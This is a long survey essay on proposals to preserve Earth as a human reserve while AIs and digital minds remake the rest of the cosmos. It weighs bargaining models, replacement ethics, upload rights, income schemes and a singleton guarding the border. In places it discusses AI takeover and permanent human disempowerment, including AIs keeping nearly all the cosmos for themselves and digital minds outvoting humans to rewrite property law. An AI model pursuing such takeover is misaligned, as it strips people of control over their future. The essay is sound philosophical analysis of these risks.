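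The essay supports this with a small bargaining model. The side with ordinary values cares 100 times as much about nearby resources as about distant ones, and the side with exotic values cares 100 times as much about distant ones. If each side has half of everything, each scores 50.5. If the first side takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, each scores 100 out of a possible 101, or 99%. The trade clearly benefits both sides, but the 99% comes from the assumed ratio of 100 to 1. With a ratio of 2 to 1, each side would get two-thirds of its maximum.

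*Stratified Utopia* gives such a division only about a 5% chance. The estimate multiplies a 75% chance that resources go to those who value them most, a 50% chance that ordinary and exotic values have comparable influence, a 45% chance that they still want different things by then, and a 30% chance that the division lasts. One commenter objects that no border would satisfy some people. Someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering would not be content with a billion galaxies if the suffering continued on Earth. The author replies that such people usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they would mind far more about what happens in the billion galaxies, but admits to having no good answer for someone who cares only about ending suffering on Earth.

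In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs which reason carefully about ethics should eventually make most important decisions, including how to use the cosmos beyond the Solar System. To make this acceptable, humans would keep "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large share of other resources. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would lose little, since they have no particular plans for distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach. But people may care what AIs build there. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that most people might be horrified if the best use of space turned out to be an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

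All these divisions depend on one side being easy to satisfy. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) gives the example of one theory that humanity should survive, in any numbers, and another that the universe should be as full as possible of happy beings. Giving humans a small region satisfies both almost perfectly. This doesn't work for two theories that call for filling the universe with different things. Nor does a small region satisfy every theory with modest demands, since many of them still hold that more good is better, even where it isn't required.

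The same difficulty may arise for ordinary people once they are rich enough. According to Forethought's essay, once people have satisfied the wants that extra money soon stops helping with, they will turn to those it keeps helping with, and will value each extra galaxy as much as the last. Someone who today would happily trade the rest of the universe for a secure Earth may later see no reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the same bargaining procedure could give very different results at different times. People who want Earth left alone therefore have a reason to reach a deal early, while most humans are still willing to give away the other galaxies.

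## Is it right to preserve Earth and remake the rest of the cosmos?

Bargains between humans and digital minds protect Earth only while neither side is sure of winning. Whether a winner should spare Earth anyway is a moral question. In the 2022 draft of *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe approach it by imagining a genie that grants humanity exactly one wish. The genie can do anything physics allows, as fast and for as long as physics allows. It could send spacecraft to distant planets, for example, or rearrange planets into Dyson swarms. But it can't do moral reasoning, so people can order it to "maximize expected utility" but not to "do whatever is good or right".

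The genie stands in for advanced AI or nanotechnology, which might give people similar power. It simplifies the question because a perfectly obedient genie would keep to any border, so nobody needs a guarantor. It also removes the option of passing the decision to a wiser mind, as Bentham's Bulldog hopes humans will, so they have to work out for themselves what to do with the cosmos.

Baum and Owe pose what they call the Difficult Question, which is whether people should replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die as a result. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the result were also the best possible arrangement of matter for happiness or wisdom. If it is good to make things better, and belonging to the human species carries no special value, replacement seems right. Yet human extinction also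 seems like a catastrophe, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of their friends and families. Someone can agree that the successors would be superior and still think it wrong to kill everyone to make room for them. Baum and Owe ask the same question about replacing all life on Earth, so it is also hard for people who don't favour humans over other species.

The Earth-Cosmos Binary proposes preserving Earth and remaking nearly everywhere else. It leaves open where the border lies, what standard applies outside it and what people do inside it, so people with very different ethics could support some version. The region outside need not contain digital minds. *Greening the Universe*, a paper by Owe, describes a civilization that spreads flourishing ecosystems across the cosmos. In *Publications*, Baum lists himself as the sole author of the 2026 version of the Earth-Cosmos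 Binary and calls it "a rough proposal".

### Reasons for a border

Baum and Owe mainly argue that the border offers a compromise between people who want to preserve what exists and people who want to replace it with something better. The second group gives up remaking Earth, and the first gives up spreading life from Earth beyond the reserve. Residents might also lose their view of some stars. If builders travelled at close to the speed of light to a star 100 light-years away and enclosed it in collectors, people on Earth would see it fade a little over 200 years after the builders set out. Baum and Owe don't expect the losses to be extreme, since people have done nearly everything they have ever done on Earth.

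But a compromise can suit both sides without being right. If those who favour replacement are correct, sparing Earth is a mistake, though a small one given the size of the cosmos. Baum and Owe therefore need reasons to compromise beyond its appeal to both sides, and they give several.

Preserving things may be valuable in itself. If so, the border belongs where remaking things becomes at least as valuable as keeping them as they are. Earth, with all its life, might be worth keeping even if a bare asteroid is not. In that case the Binary would be the best outcome available rather than a compromise. Baum and Owe suggest this without estimating either value. The condition is demanding because, if a remade Earth could hold a trillion times as much happiness as the present one, keeping Earth as it is would have to be worth more than that entire difference. Someone who believes this probably thinks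 that much else matters besides happiness, or that extra happiness matters less once the cosmos is full of it. The argument also favours a narrow border, because it gives little reason to keep lifeless planets that Earth doesn't need.

The Binary might also prevent a war. Baum and Owe suggest that people could fight over whether to build the technology, as de Garis predicted, or over who gets to build it, and they cite an estimate that the world has 13,400 nuclear weapons. If the technology no longer threatened humans, both sides might accept it. Baum and Owe concede that people could still quarrel over the three variables, and de Garis's Terrans would have to trust that the border would hold. But even a modest reduction in the chance of such a war would be very valuable.

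Baum and Owe add that a political compromise is fair to those who take part, since nobody has to accept something they object to. But almost everyone the decision affects will be absent, including future humans and digital minds that don't exist yet. Baum and Owe think the best anyone can do is appoint proxies for them.

A border around Earth also limits the damage if the plan for the rest of the cosmos fails. If people told an AI to maximize happiness and it filled the cosmos with smiley faces, which could be worth nothing, they would still have Earth. Baum and Owe admit in a footnote that this only works if the border itself survives the failure. The border protects well against a badly chosen goal, such as filling space with machines that turn out to feel nothing. It is weaker against an AI that misinterprets its instructions, because the AI may also misinterpret the one about Earth. Still,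 "leave everything inside this sphere alone" is a far simpler instruction than "make everything outside it happy", so an AI could easily get the first right and the second wrong.

Someone who is unsure what to wish for could also wait. Baum and Owe mention two proposals for this: Ben Goertzel's "AI nanny", an AI that would guide humanity through a period of careful thought, and Toby Ord's "long reflection", which humans would lead themselves. Baum and Owe leave open whether waiting would be better than the Binary. This is a large omission, because waiting also preserves Earth, and it doesn't commit the other galaxies to a standard that people may come to regret. Its main drawback is that everyone has to wait, including those most eager to start.

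### Remaking everything, or nothing

The argument for improving the rest of the cosmos can also be applied to Earth. Someone who values ecosystems for their richness might rather turn a desert into a forest than preserve it, and by the same reasoning might want to turn Earth into something better still. Baum and Owe accept that this reasoning is sound if moral value should be optimized. They also find the arguments against favouring a species simply for being that species "absolutely compelling". They prefer the Binary for the reasons above, but say they can't definitively reject the case for remaking Earth too.

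This is the main reason Baum and Owe call their own case strong but not definitive. Another reason is that the future might contain infinite value. If it does, adding or subtracting any finite amount makes no difference to the total, so ordinary arithmetic can't show that a cosmos with Earth in it is better or worse than one without. Current physics suggests that infinite value may be impossible, but even a small chance of it causes the problem. Baum and Owe leave the problem unsolved. It affects every theory that adds up value across space and time, so it counts no more against the Binary than against its rivals.

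Some people, at the other extreme, would leave the whole cosmos roughly as it is. Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, calls Earth "a fertile oasis" in mostly empty, sterile space. But Baum and Owe cite him for the view that natural processes have value even where nothing lives, because they are the creative forces that produced everything, including life. Other writers object that imposing an Earth-based idea of value on other worlds is parochial.

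Baum and Owe reply that hardly anyone would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, so turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. This is a persuasive argument for making dead planets more like Earth, but most plans for radical optimization would turn them into computers, and a preference for forests over bare rock doesn't show that computers are better than either. The Binary would also give people who love Earth everything they most want while offering very little to people who hold Rolston's view, who would lose nearly all the untouched planets they love.

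Baum and Owe also consider letting the two populations mix. Optimized beings might help solve problems on Earth, and might enjoy having humans around as pets or historical specimens. They answer that Earth would no longer be preserved in any substantial sense, and that beings who liked human pets might like a whole wildlife preserve even more. They would allow a somewhat blurry border. Their answer is reasonable if the optimized beings are strange and vastly superior to humans, but the people who most want to mix might be uploads with relatives on Earth.

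### Slices, shells and holes

If people can't agree on a single standard for space beyond Earth, they could divide it. In one variant, space is cut like a pie with Earth at its centre, and each slice follows a different set of values. One slice might be filled with pleasure and another with forests. The slices need not be equal, and Baum and Owe leave their sizes to a later moral or political process. Unlike the shells of *Stratified Utopia*, slices give every group both near and distant space. This makes equal shares easy to measure, but it gives up the gains from trade between people who care about nearby places and people who don't.

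Baum and Owe suggest using shells for a different purpose, to keep older digital minds in place while an AI uses better designs further out. The AI will probably remake the region just outside the reserve first, and it may discover better designs as it expands. The minds nearest Earth would then be out of date and would face the Difficult Question themselves. Leaving them in place might give digital minds their own reason to respect Earth's border, since the rule that protects humans would also protect them from their successors.

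Another variant also preserves other inhabited places. Baum and Owe compare extraterrestrials to the Indigenous peoples whom settlers on Earth treated terribly, and propose reserves around their worlds and any other places of special value. A map of the result would look like Swiss cheese, so they call it Indigenous Cosmic Cheese. Humans would have to include these reserves in their wish, because extraterrestrials weaker than the expanding AI couldn't insist on them. It would be odd for humans to leave them out after asking much stronger beings to spare humanity. Baum and Owe also mention that Earth might already lie inside such a reserve, designed to hide the remade cosmos from the people in it.

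### Should humans make way?

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently. Shiller assumes engineers will be able to give these creatures every morally important trait, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and to leave out human vices such as cruelty.

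Shiller's argument starts from a duty that most people accept. It would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own benefit if later generations suffered far more than we gained, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to our choice. Shiller can find no good way to accept this duty while rejecting a duty to greatly improve the lives of later generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. In both cases our choice affects which people are born, so it makes no particular person better or worse off. He concludes that if artificial children would have far better lives than biological ones, we should choose to have artificial children.

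Shiller's plan involves no killing or force. Each generation would be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this the "good and decent thing for us to do as a species" but doesn't say whether people are obliged to do it.

He replies to three objections:

- **Imperfection gives human lives their depth.** Shiller says designers could build in whatever amount of imperfection is best, and it would be very lucky if humans already had it. Nobody teaches their children to manage money badly so that solvency will mean more to them later.
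- **Medicine could perfect humans instead.** He thinks it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that evolution didn't make easy to fix. Even perfect humans would still need food and space.
- **Humans add to the world's diversity.** He thinks artificial creatures could be much more varied than humans. If the species itself is valuable, he would keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

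This last concession brings Shiller close to proposing a reserve. He and the supporters of the Binary could both end up favoring a modest human population, and would then disagree mainly about how much land it should have. Shiller wrote about "our planet's resources", and on a single planet, every field that feeds a human family is unavailable to artificial creatures. If they could use other stars, sparing Earth would deprive them of only a very small share of the available resources, though a strict total utilitarian would still object. But Shiller's own principle requires only sacrifices that are comparatively small for us, and for many people, having no grandchildren would be a great sacrifice.

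Shiller also asks what is valuable in humans that designers couldn't reproduce. The obvious candidate is that humans are natural, but he thinks it is ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue. A better candidate may be people's attachment to particular things. Someone who loves Welsh wouldn't be consoled by a richer language replacing it, even if no speaker was harmed. Shiller compares attachment to one's own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Some attachments are like those biases, but loving your own family usually isn't, provided you don't take what other people are owed. Shiller accepts that readers who find his conclusion absurd may treat it as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

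### Cutting the cord

Shiller adds in a footnote that it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. Lauren Holt (2021) takes nearly the opposite view in *Why shouldn't we cut the human-biosphere umbilical cord?* Holt argues that even if advanced technology let a civilization flourish without the biosphere, on Earth or away from it, the separation would be inherently risky and likely to endanger the biosphere, which has value of its own. Holt concludes that separation is undesirable unless people do it to reduce their harm to the biosphere.

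Holt's argument supports preserving Earth but casts doubt on separating it from the rest of the cosmos. A civilization that depends on forests and oceans has a selfish reason to look after them. Digital minds in space would have no such reason, and they would be far more powerful than the humans who still depended on Earth. But Holt's exception could apply to the Binary. Earth might recover if mining, industry and most of the population moved into space, depending on whether the harm they cause moved with them or still reached Earth.

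*Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* argues that people who value ecosystems for their own sake have strong reasons to keep industrial civilization going, because only humanity could develop the means to prevent the biosphere's premature destruction. Digital minds could presumably do this too, so the argument supports keeping some capable civilization that cares about Earth, whether or not its members are human. It also counts against a reserve whose residents have given up advanced technology, unless someone outside has agreed to protect the biosphere for them.

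### Can an upload come home?

Suppose a man from Lisbon has himself uploaded in a process that destroys his body. He lives on a computer in space for ten years, then wants to return to his wife and daughters. If Earth is reserved for biological humans, would turning him away wrong him?

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, called carbon-chauvinism "objectionable on the same grounds as racism". Shulman and Bostrom adopt a more exact version of this view from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination is that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. If a man whose mind is uploaded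 still thinks and feels as he did, he matters as much as before, even though he now runs on silicon and was created from a scan.

Equal moral status doesn't give anyone the right to live wherever they like. A Kenyan and a Canadian have the same moral status, yet Canada can refuse to let the Kenyan settle there. Some philosophers object to that as well, but few people think it denies that Kenyans matter. Equal moral status therefore doesn't rule out a border around Earth, but it does require a better reason for excluding digital minds than their substrate.

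Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such rules by asking whether we would accept them for biological beings in the same circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, they write, societies would probably limit how many each person could make. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their duplicates. Similar limits on digital minds would then be fair.

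The man from Lisbon could agree to live in one body at a time, think at human speed, leave his mind unaltered and use no more energy than his neighbours. He would then be no more dangerous than he was before he left. The guards might reply that they have no way of checking, and that an upload who broke the rules could make a million copies of himself by the next morning. This is a good reason to keep him out, much as a port might quarantine a healthy passenger whom doctors can't yet test, but only until the guards have a reliable test.

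They could also point out that he agreed to go. Moravec's emigrants gave up the right to live on Earth for a severance payment, and a person who renounces citizenship today can't usually demand it back. The argument is fair if he understood the terms, but it wouldn't apply to someone uploaded without permission, or to a copy who woke up in space and had never agreed to leave.

Copies raise a further difficulty. If the scan had left the man's body alive, the original might still be at home in Lisbon. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Both men would have equal moral status, but that wouldn't determine which of them is married. Perhaps they would have to share one right of residence, as duplicates might share a vote.

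The remaining reason to exclude the man is the residents' wish to live only among people with biological bodies. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether people may favour those who are closely integrated into their communities, and point out that this would include digital minds who had become part of social life. By that standard, the man has a better claim to live in Lisbon than a biological human who grew up on Mars and has never seen Earth. Baum and Owe's worry about mixing is a reason to keep out large numbers of superior beings, but one man with ordinary abilities would hardly change the planet. Once guards could check his promises, a blanket ban would be very hard to justify to him.

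How much the ban hurts him also depends on where the border runs. If it lies just above the atmosphere, he can live in orbit and talk to his daughters every evening without a noticeable delay. If it is as far out as Neptune, he has to wait about eight hours for a reply, which would make exile much lonelier, though the wider border might make humans safer.

Most digital minds would never have lived on Earth and might not care to visit, but they could still object that humans are using resources they need more. Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which digital minds multiply until wages barely keep them running, and their owners delete them as soon as newer models appear. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* concludes that we would probably owe AIs with human-like minds more moral consideration than we owe human strangers. If so, it would be hard to dismiss their claim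 to Earth's sunlight. Limits on copying would ease this conflict because fewer minds would compete for the same energy.

Humans could design digital minds to endorse humanity's claim to Earth, but Shulman and Bostrom question whether consent obtained that way is fair. Parents routinely teach their children to respect existing institutions, yet many people would object to parents who engineered that respect into their children's genes. Under Bostrom's 2001 principles, people shouldn't create beings they expect to harm the interests of those who already exist. Humans could follow this rule by never creating minds that would want Earth for themselves, but it wouldn't help with uploaded people such as the man from Lisbon, who was attached to Earth before he was scanned.

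## What would humans get, and would it be enough?

An Earth-only reserve and Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% of the reachable cosmos would both give humans a tiny share, but they differ in size by a factor of more than 10²⁵. The 2025 forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so 0.01% would be about 400,000 galaxies.

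The table treats every reachable galaxy as a copy of the Milky Way with 100 billion stars, which probably overstates the figures in the last row. Power means all the starlight in the reserve, and the last column divides it equally among 8 billion people.

| Reserve | Power | Mass | One person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth with its sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | 21 million watts of sunlight |
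| The Solar System | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 × 10³⁰ kg | A quarter as much power as all of Earth's sunlight |
| The Milky Way | About 10³⁷ watts | About 10⁴¹ kg of stars and gas | 12 stars |
| 0.01% of the reachable cosmos | About 4 × 10⁴² watts | About 4 × 10⁴⁶ kg | 5 million stars |

Even the smallest reserve has plenty of energy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth receives about 8,500 times that from the Sun. Residents couldn't take all of it, because sunlight also warms the planet, drives the rain and feeds plants. But covering roughly half the Sahara with today's solar panels would supply ten times present use, or 25 kilowatts per person, more than twice what an American uses now.

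A reserve the size of the Solar System has about two billion times as much power, but people who stayed on Earth could use very little of it there, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If they brought in 60 times their present consumption from space, the planet would warm by roughly one or two degrees. Most of the mass is also hard to use, because the Sun makes up 99.8% of it, as a comment on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out. The rest has the mass of a few hundred Earths, and anyone who wanted more would have to take the Sun apart.

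For biological humans, the larger reserves mainly provide room for more people over a longer time. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives. His low estimate for biological humans throughout the accessible universe is 10³⁴ years. Keeping only Earth would therefore give biological humans at most one part in 10¹⁶ of the years of life they could have had, while 0.01% of the cosmos would give them a trillion times as many years as Earth.

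### Why not just pay people?

Humans could receive their share as income instead of territory, as in Moravec's pension. This works only if someone limits who else can receive the income. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, funded by taxes, for people whose jobs AI has taken. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it and copy themselves quickly, an equal payment to everyone will fall until it no longer keeps a human alive.

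Suppose a government has $160 trillion a year to distribute, which is $20,000 for each of 8 billion people. A human needs $1,000 a year to survive, and a digital mind needs $10. A billion digital minds join the scheme, and their number doubles every month. After a little over seven months, the annual payment falls to $1,000. After fourteen months it is about $10, which is still enough to run a digital mind for a year but would keep a human alive for less than four days. These figures are invented, but even a thousand times as much money would delay the result by only ten months.

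Sending the money wherever it does the most good would leave humans out even sooner, since $1,000 could support either one human or a hundred digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that humans can avoid this only if the law favours them over minds with greater needs, limits copying, or both. They add that under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds would soon have enough votes to rewrite the tax and property laws.

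More optimistic calculations tend to assume that the number of recipients stays about the same. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Scott Alexander writes in *Open Thread 415* that once the economy has grown a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are now, and that after it has grown a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. These shares would be enough for 8 billion people, but if recipients multiply as fast as the economy grows, 1% of it will give each of them no more than it would today.

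Only residents can draw on a reserve's sunlight, farmland and minerals, so digital minds can multiply elsewhere without reducing a resident's share. A reserve still favours humans over minds that may need the resources more, so it needs the same moral defence as an unequal income. Its advantage is practical, since residents can grow their own food and don't depend on a payment that others vote on every year.

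Residents could still lose the reserve by selling it. In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, people receive claims on space that they can trade. The 2026 post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes banning sales of space claims, their use as collateral, and thousand-year leases. If Earth had the same rule, a family in Kenya couldn't sell its farm to a computing company from the asteroid belt at any price. The family might resent that, but without such a rule, individual sales could gradually eliminate the reserve.

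### Living in the reserve

Most proposals leave the rules of residence open. Baum and Owe expect life on Earth to continue more or less as it is, perhaps with substantial improvements from advanced technology.

The hardest rule to write is probably the one about enhancement. Moravec would have let people improve themselves within broad human bounds, but bounds based on what people have already reached will drift. If the rule let doctors extend anyone's life to 5% beyond the longest on record, which is now 122 years, people could live to 527 after the record had risen to the limit 30 times. A fixed limit would avoid this, but it would hold everyone's descendants to the standards of whoever wrote it.

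It would help to decide what the limit is for. If it is meant to protect people from their neighbours, it could forbid thinking a thousand times faster than everyone else but allow people to live for 500 years in perfect health, since that makes nobody very dangerous. If it is meant to keep human life recognisable, 500-year lives might be a bigger problem than a good memory implant, because they would change marriage, work and inheritance for everyone.

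Bostrom warns that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. A strict rule on Earth wouldn't do this if people could leave and change themselves elsewhere, so the right to leave is important. That right needs rules. A child born on Earth never agreed to live as an unenhanced human, and someone has to decide how old she must be before she can choose to change. She also needs to understand what she is choosing, which is difficult if the scan that uploads her destroys her body.

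People who leave the reserve also need something to live on. Moravec promised emigrants a severance payment. If each of them takes an equal share of the reserve's resources, the reserve shrinks with every departure, but if they take nothing, only people with a sponsor outside can afford to go.

Free departure would also affect who stays. The people keenest on enhancement would leave, and if children tend to share their parents' attitude to it, each generation that remains would want it less than the last. That would make the reserve more stable, though some residents might find it dull. Coming back should be easy for someone who has spent ten years working on Mars in an unaltered body, and much harder for someone who has been uploaded.

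Residents would also need to limit their numbers. At 1% growth a year, 8 billion people would become about 170 trillion in a thousand years. Each person would then have about one kilowatt of sunlight. Crops turn perhaps 1% of sunlight into food, so that would provide a tenth of the energy a human body needs. Using all of the Sun's power would delay this point by only about 2,200 years. If medicine ended death from old age, even two children per couple would add 8 billion people every generation. With one child per couple, the population would level off at about 16 billion.

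Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting very fast reproduction by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or by having a government issue permits under a quota. Their concern is how quickly digital minds can copy themselves, but similar rules might suit people who live for centuries. Residents who insist on limits for digital minds would find it awkward to reject all limits on themselves.

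Baum and Owe suggest that Earth could stay as politically divided as it is now. This would spare residents a world government, but some rules only work if every country keeps them. If one government allowed a laboratory to build a superintelligence, a border above the atmosphere would protect nobody. Either the countries of Earth would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence together, or an outside guarantor would have to police the reserve from within. Policing it from within would give the guarantor far more power over daily life than guarding the border would.

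*Sanctuary for Humans* promises Earth only to people, so if every human eventually chose to leave, digital minds might regard it as vacant even though other animals still lived there. Preserving Earth as it is would also preserve factory farming, unless the rules ended it. Residents who kept running factory farms would have little standing to ask stronger minds to protect the weak. Shulman and Bostrom want lasting protection for animals as well as humans, and they say that present treatment of animals involves "very widespread and horrific abuses".

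### Is a comfortable corner enough?

Suppose residents settle all this and live long, healthy lives. People still disagree about whether that would be a good outcome for humanity.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a permanent underclass. He thinks the future will probably bring either total annihilation or plenty for everyone. Even in the unlikely case that a few oligarchs own nearly everything, he says, other people will be fine. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst they can expect is "a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies". *On Owning Galaxies* objects that expecting today's property rights to survive superintelligence shows little imagination. But Alexander's point about comfort doesn't depend on who owns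 the moon, because a person can live very well on a minute fraction of a very large economy.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts the point about comfort but does not conclude that all is well. The post predicts that AIs will probably let humanity survive and flourish but keep nearly all of the cosmos for themselves. In a comment, its author gives a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmos, and perhaps a 1% chance that AIs distort humanity's future against its wishes, which leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment.

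According to the post, life in this future would likely be good because superintelligent AIs won't need anything from humans. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them and suffering is a side effect of getting it. If a superintelligence decided to keep humans around, which is a separate question, it would have no such motive to mistreat them and would need very few resources to keep them happy.

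Humans would lose room to grow. Nobody limited to the small human share of resources could ever match the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. In the very distant future, when stars have burned out and resources run short, a small share would also mean shorter lives or fewer of them. These losses would matter much less to people who want an ordinary human life than to those who want to become something much larger than human. The post includes the second group in "the future of humanity", which it says might eventually contain few biological humans or none.

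The author also thinks humans would be rushing needlessly to give up the cosmos. If they waited a thousand years before building superintelligence, they might learn to do it without handing nearly everything to AIs. The author estimates that the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach every few years, so a thousand-year delay would lose a few hundred galaxies out of 4 billion, or about one in ten million. This is a strong argument if people can enforce such a delay. The delay would mainly harm people alive today, who would die without whatever medicine superintelligence could have given them, and the author admits that this is the main objection left.

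### When would it be a catastrophe?

Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its potential to develop in desirable ways. A future can therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it is happy. In what he calls a flawed realization, a civilization develops the best technology possible but achieves only a small part of its potential value and can never correct this.

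By Bostrom's definition, a future that includes the reserve could be a catastrophe or a success, depending on what happens elsewhere. If people on Earth lived well for a billion years while machines that feel nothing filled the other galaxies, the future would resemble one of his examples of a flawed realization, in which a wealthy civilization's machines lack consciousness. One contented planet would barely change the total value. If the other galaxies instead held vast numbers of wise and happy digital minds, Earth-originating life might have fulfilled its potential, even if life on Earth were exactly the same.

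Bostrom can count that second case as a triumph for humanity because he uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. *Existential risk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes a statement from his former institute that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is stricter, counting alien AIs as part of humanity's future only if people properly understood them and, on reflection, endorsed them as a good part of it. Someone who cares only about biological humans would be stricter still, and might call any Earth-only reserve a catastrophe because it gives up nearly all the human lives that space could support.

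### More galaxies or a better lock?

People who call permanent disempowerment a catastrophe may be objecting to having too few resources or too little power, and the two complaints call for different remedies. Suppose humans were offered either a thousand galaxies that a superintelligence could take back at any time, or Earth alone with a border that nobody could ever break. Someone who mainly wants resources might choose the galaxies, while someone who mainly fears being at another's mercy would choose Earth.

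*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* complains mainly about resources. It argues that people soon tire of larger mansions but not of more years of life, and that the years available grow roughly in proportion to the resources a person controls. Someone with one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand galaxies. The author still ranks the scenario among the best few percent of likely futures and would be grateful for it.

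This argument is persuasive for digital minds, which can turn almost any amount of energy into more life. It is much less persuasive for people on Earth who must stay within the present human range. If the rules forbid a resident to live past 130, a thousand more galaxies won't give her another year, so her complaint is about the rules. Extra galaxies could still allow more people to exist, but that wouldn't lengthen her life.

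The complaint about power applies to reserves of every size. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that you are unfree if someone can interfere in your choices without having to consider your interests or opinions, even if they never do. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A government's citizens can remain free because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow concludes that even a friendly one would make humans unfree, and that researchers should stop work that might produce one.

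Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same argument would count against God. God could also interfere whenever he chose, and nobody could remove him from power. Anyone who wants God to exist must therefore reject some part of Sparrow's argument. This won't persuade readers who have no such wish, but it raises the question of why domination is bad. If people would accept a perfectly good master, perhaps they mainly fear that a master will turn cruel or careless, and a sufficiently reliable guarantor could remove that fear. But if domination is bad in itself, no guarantor stronger than humanity could be good enough.

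Sparrow allows that humans might stay free if an AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a mind with them would be a genuine agent. Luck replies to the second doubt that most people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Sparrow also worries that an AI with fixed motives might have a fixed idea of what is good for people, which they could never correct. This worry seems more serious. It is a point in favour of the reserve, because an AI that only guards a border needs a much simpler idea of human interests than one that runs people's lives.

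Residents would also lose any say over the rest of the cosmos, however secure they were at home. Some may be glad to give up that responsibility. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. But aristocrats who lost their privileges could still become ordinary citizens of the new society, and their grandchildren could vote in it. Residents of Earth would have to stop being unenhanced humans to get a vote in the society that had overtaken them.

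Humans might also have reason to regret the agreement. Bostrom points out that even if a reliable genie granted humanity any future it wished for, people could choose one that seemed ideal but turned out to be dismal. He therefore thinks it very valuable for humanity to remain able to recognise mistakes and change course. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light-years at the start and deciding about each further shell of space later. This rule is meant to prevent permanent inequality, but it could also give people on Earth a lasting say in what happens elsewhere. It would be hard to enforce, because people on Earth would have to restrain digital minds that were already much closer to the next shell.

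Without that kind of influence, residents would have to rely on others to leave them alone. Small countries already live this way. Liechtenstein has no army, and either of its neighbors, Switzerland and Austria, could quickly occupy it. Few Liechtensteiners think of themselves as anyone's pets, partly because an invader would have to answer to other countries. People on Earth would be much less secure if nobody else were strong enough to object.

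## Could a single superintelligence guarantee the reserve?

People on Earth would be safer from powerful neighbours if the strongest power were on their side. The most direct way to arrange this is to build a single superintelligence whose goal is for humans to keep Earth, and to let it police the border against everyone else, including other superintelligences. It would be a singleton, meaning that no rival could overrule it. Moravec instead gave the policing to many robot companies bound by corporate law, and expected that law to become less effective in space. This singleton would need no law to restrain it, because protecting the reserve would be its own goal.

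### Where the idea comes from

Several writers have described a supreme machine guardian, but few of them had a human territory in mind.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected a friendly superintelligence to become a "Sysop", a single operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. The Sysop would control matter much as an operating system controls memory, where one program can't overwrite another's memory without permission. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man can do anything he likes with the matter he owns, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, the Sysop blocks him with an error message.

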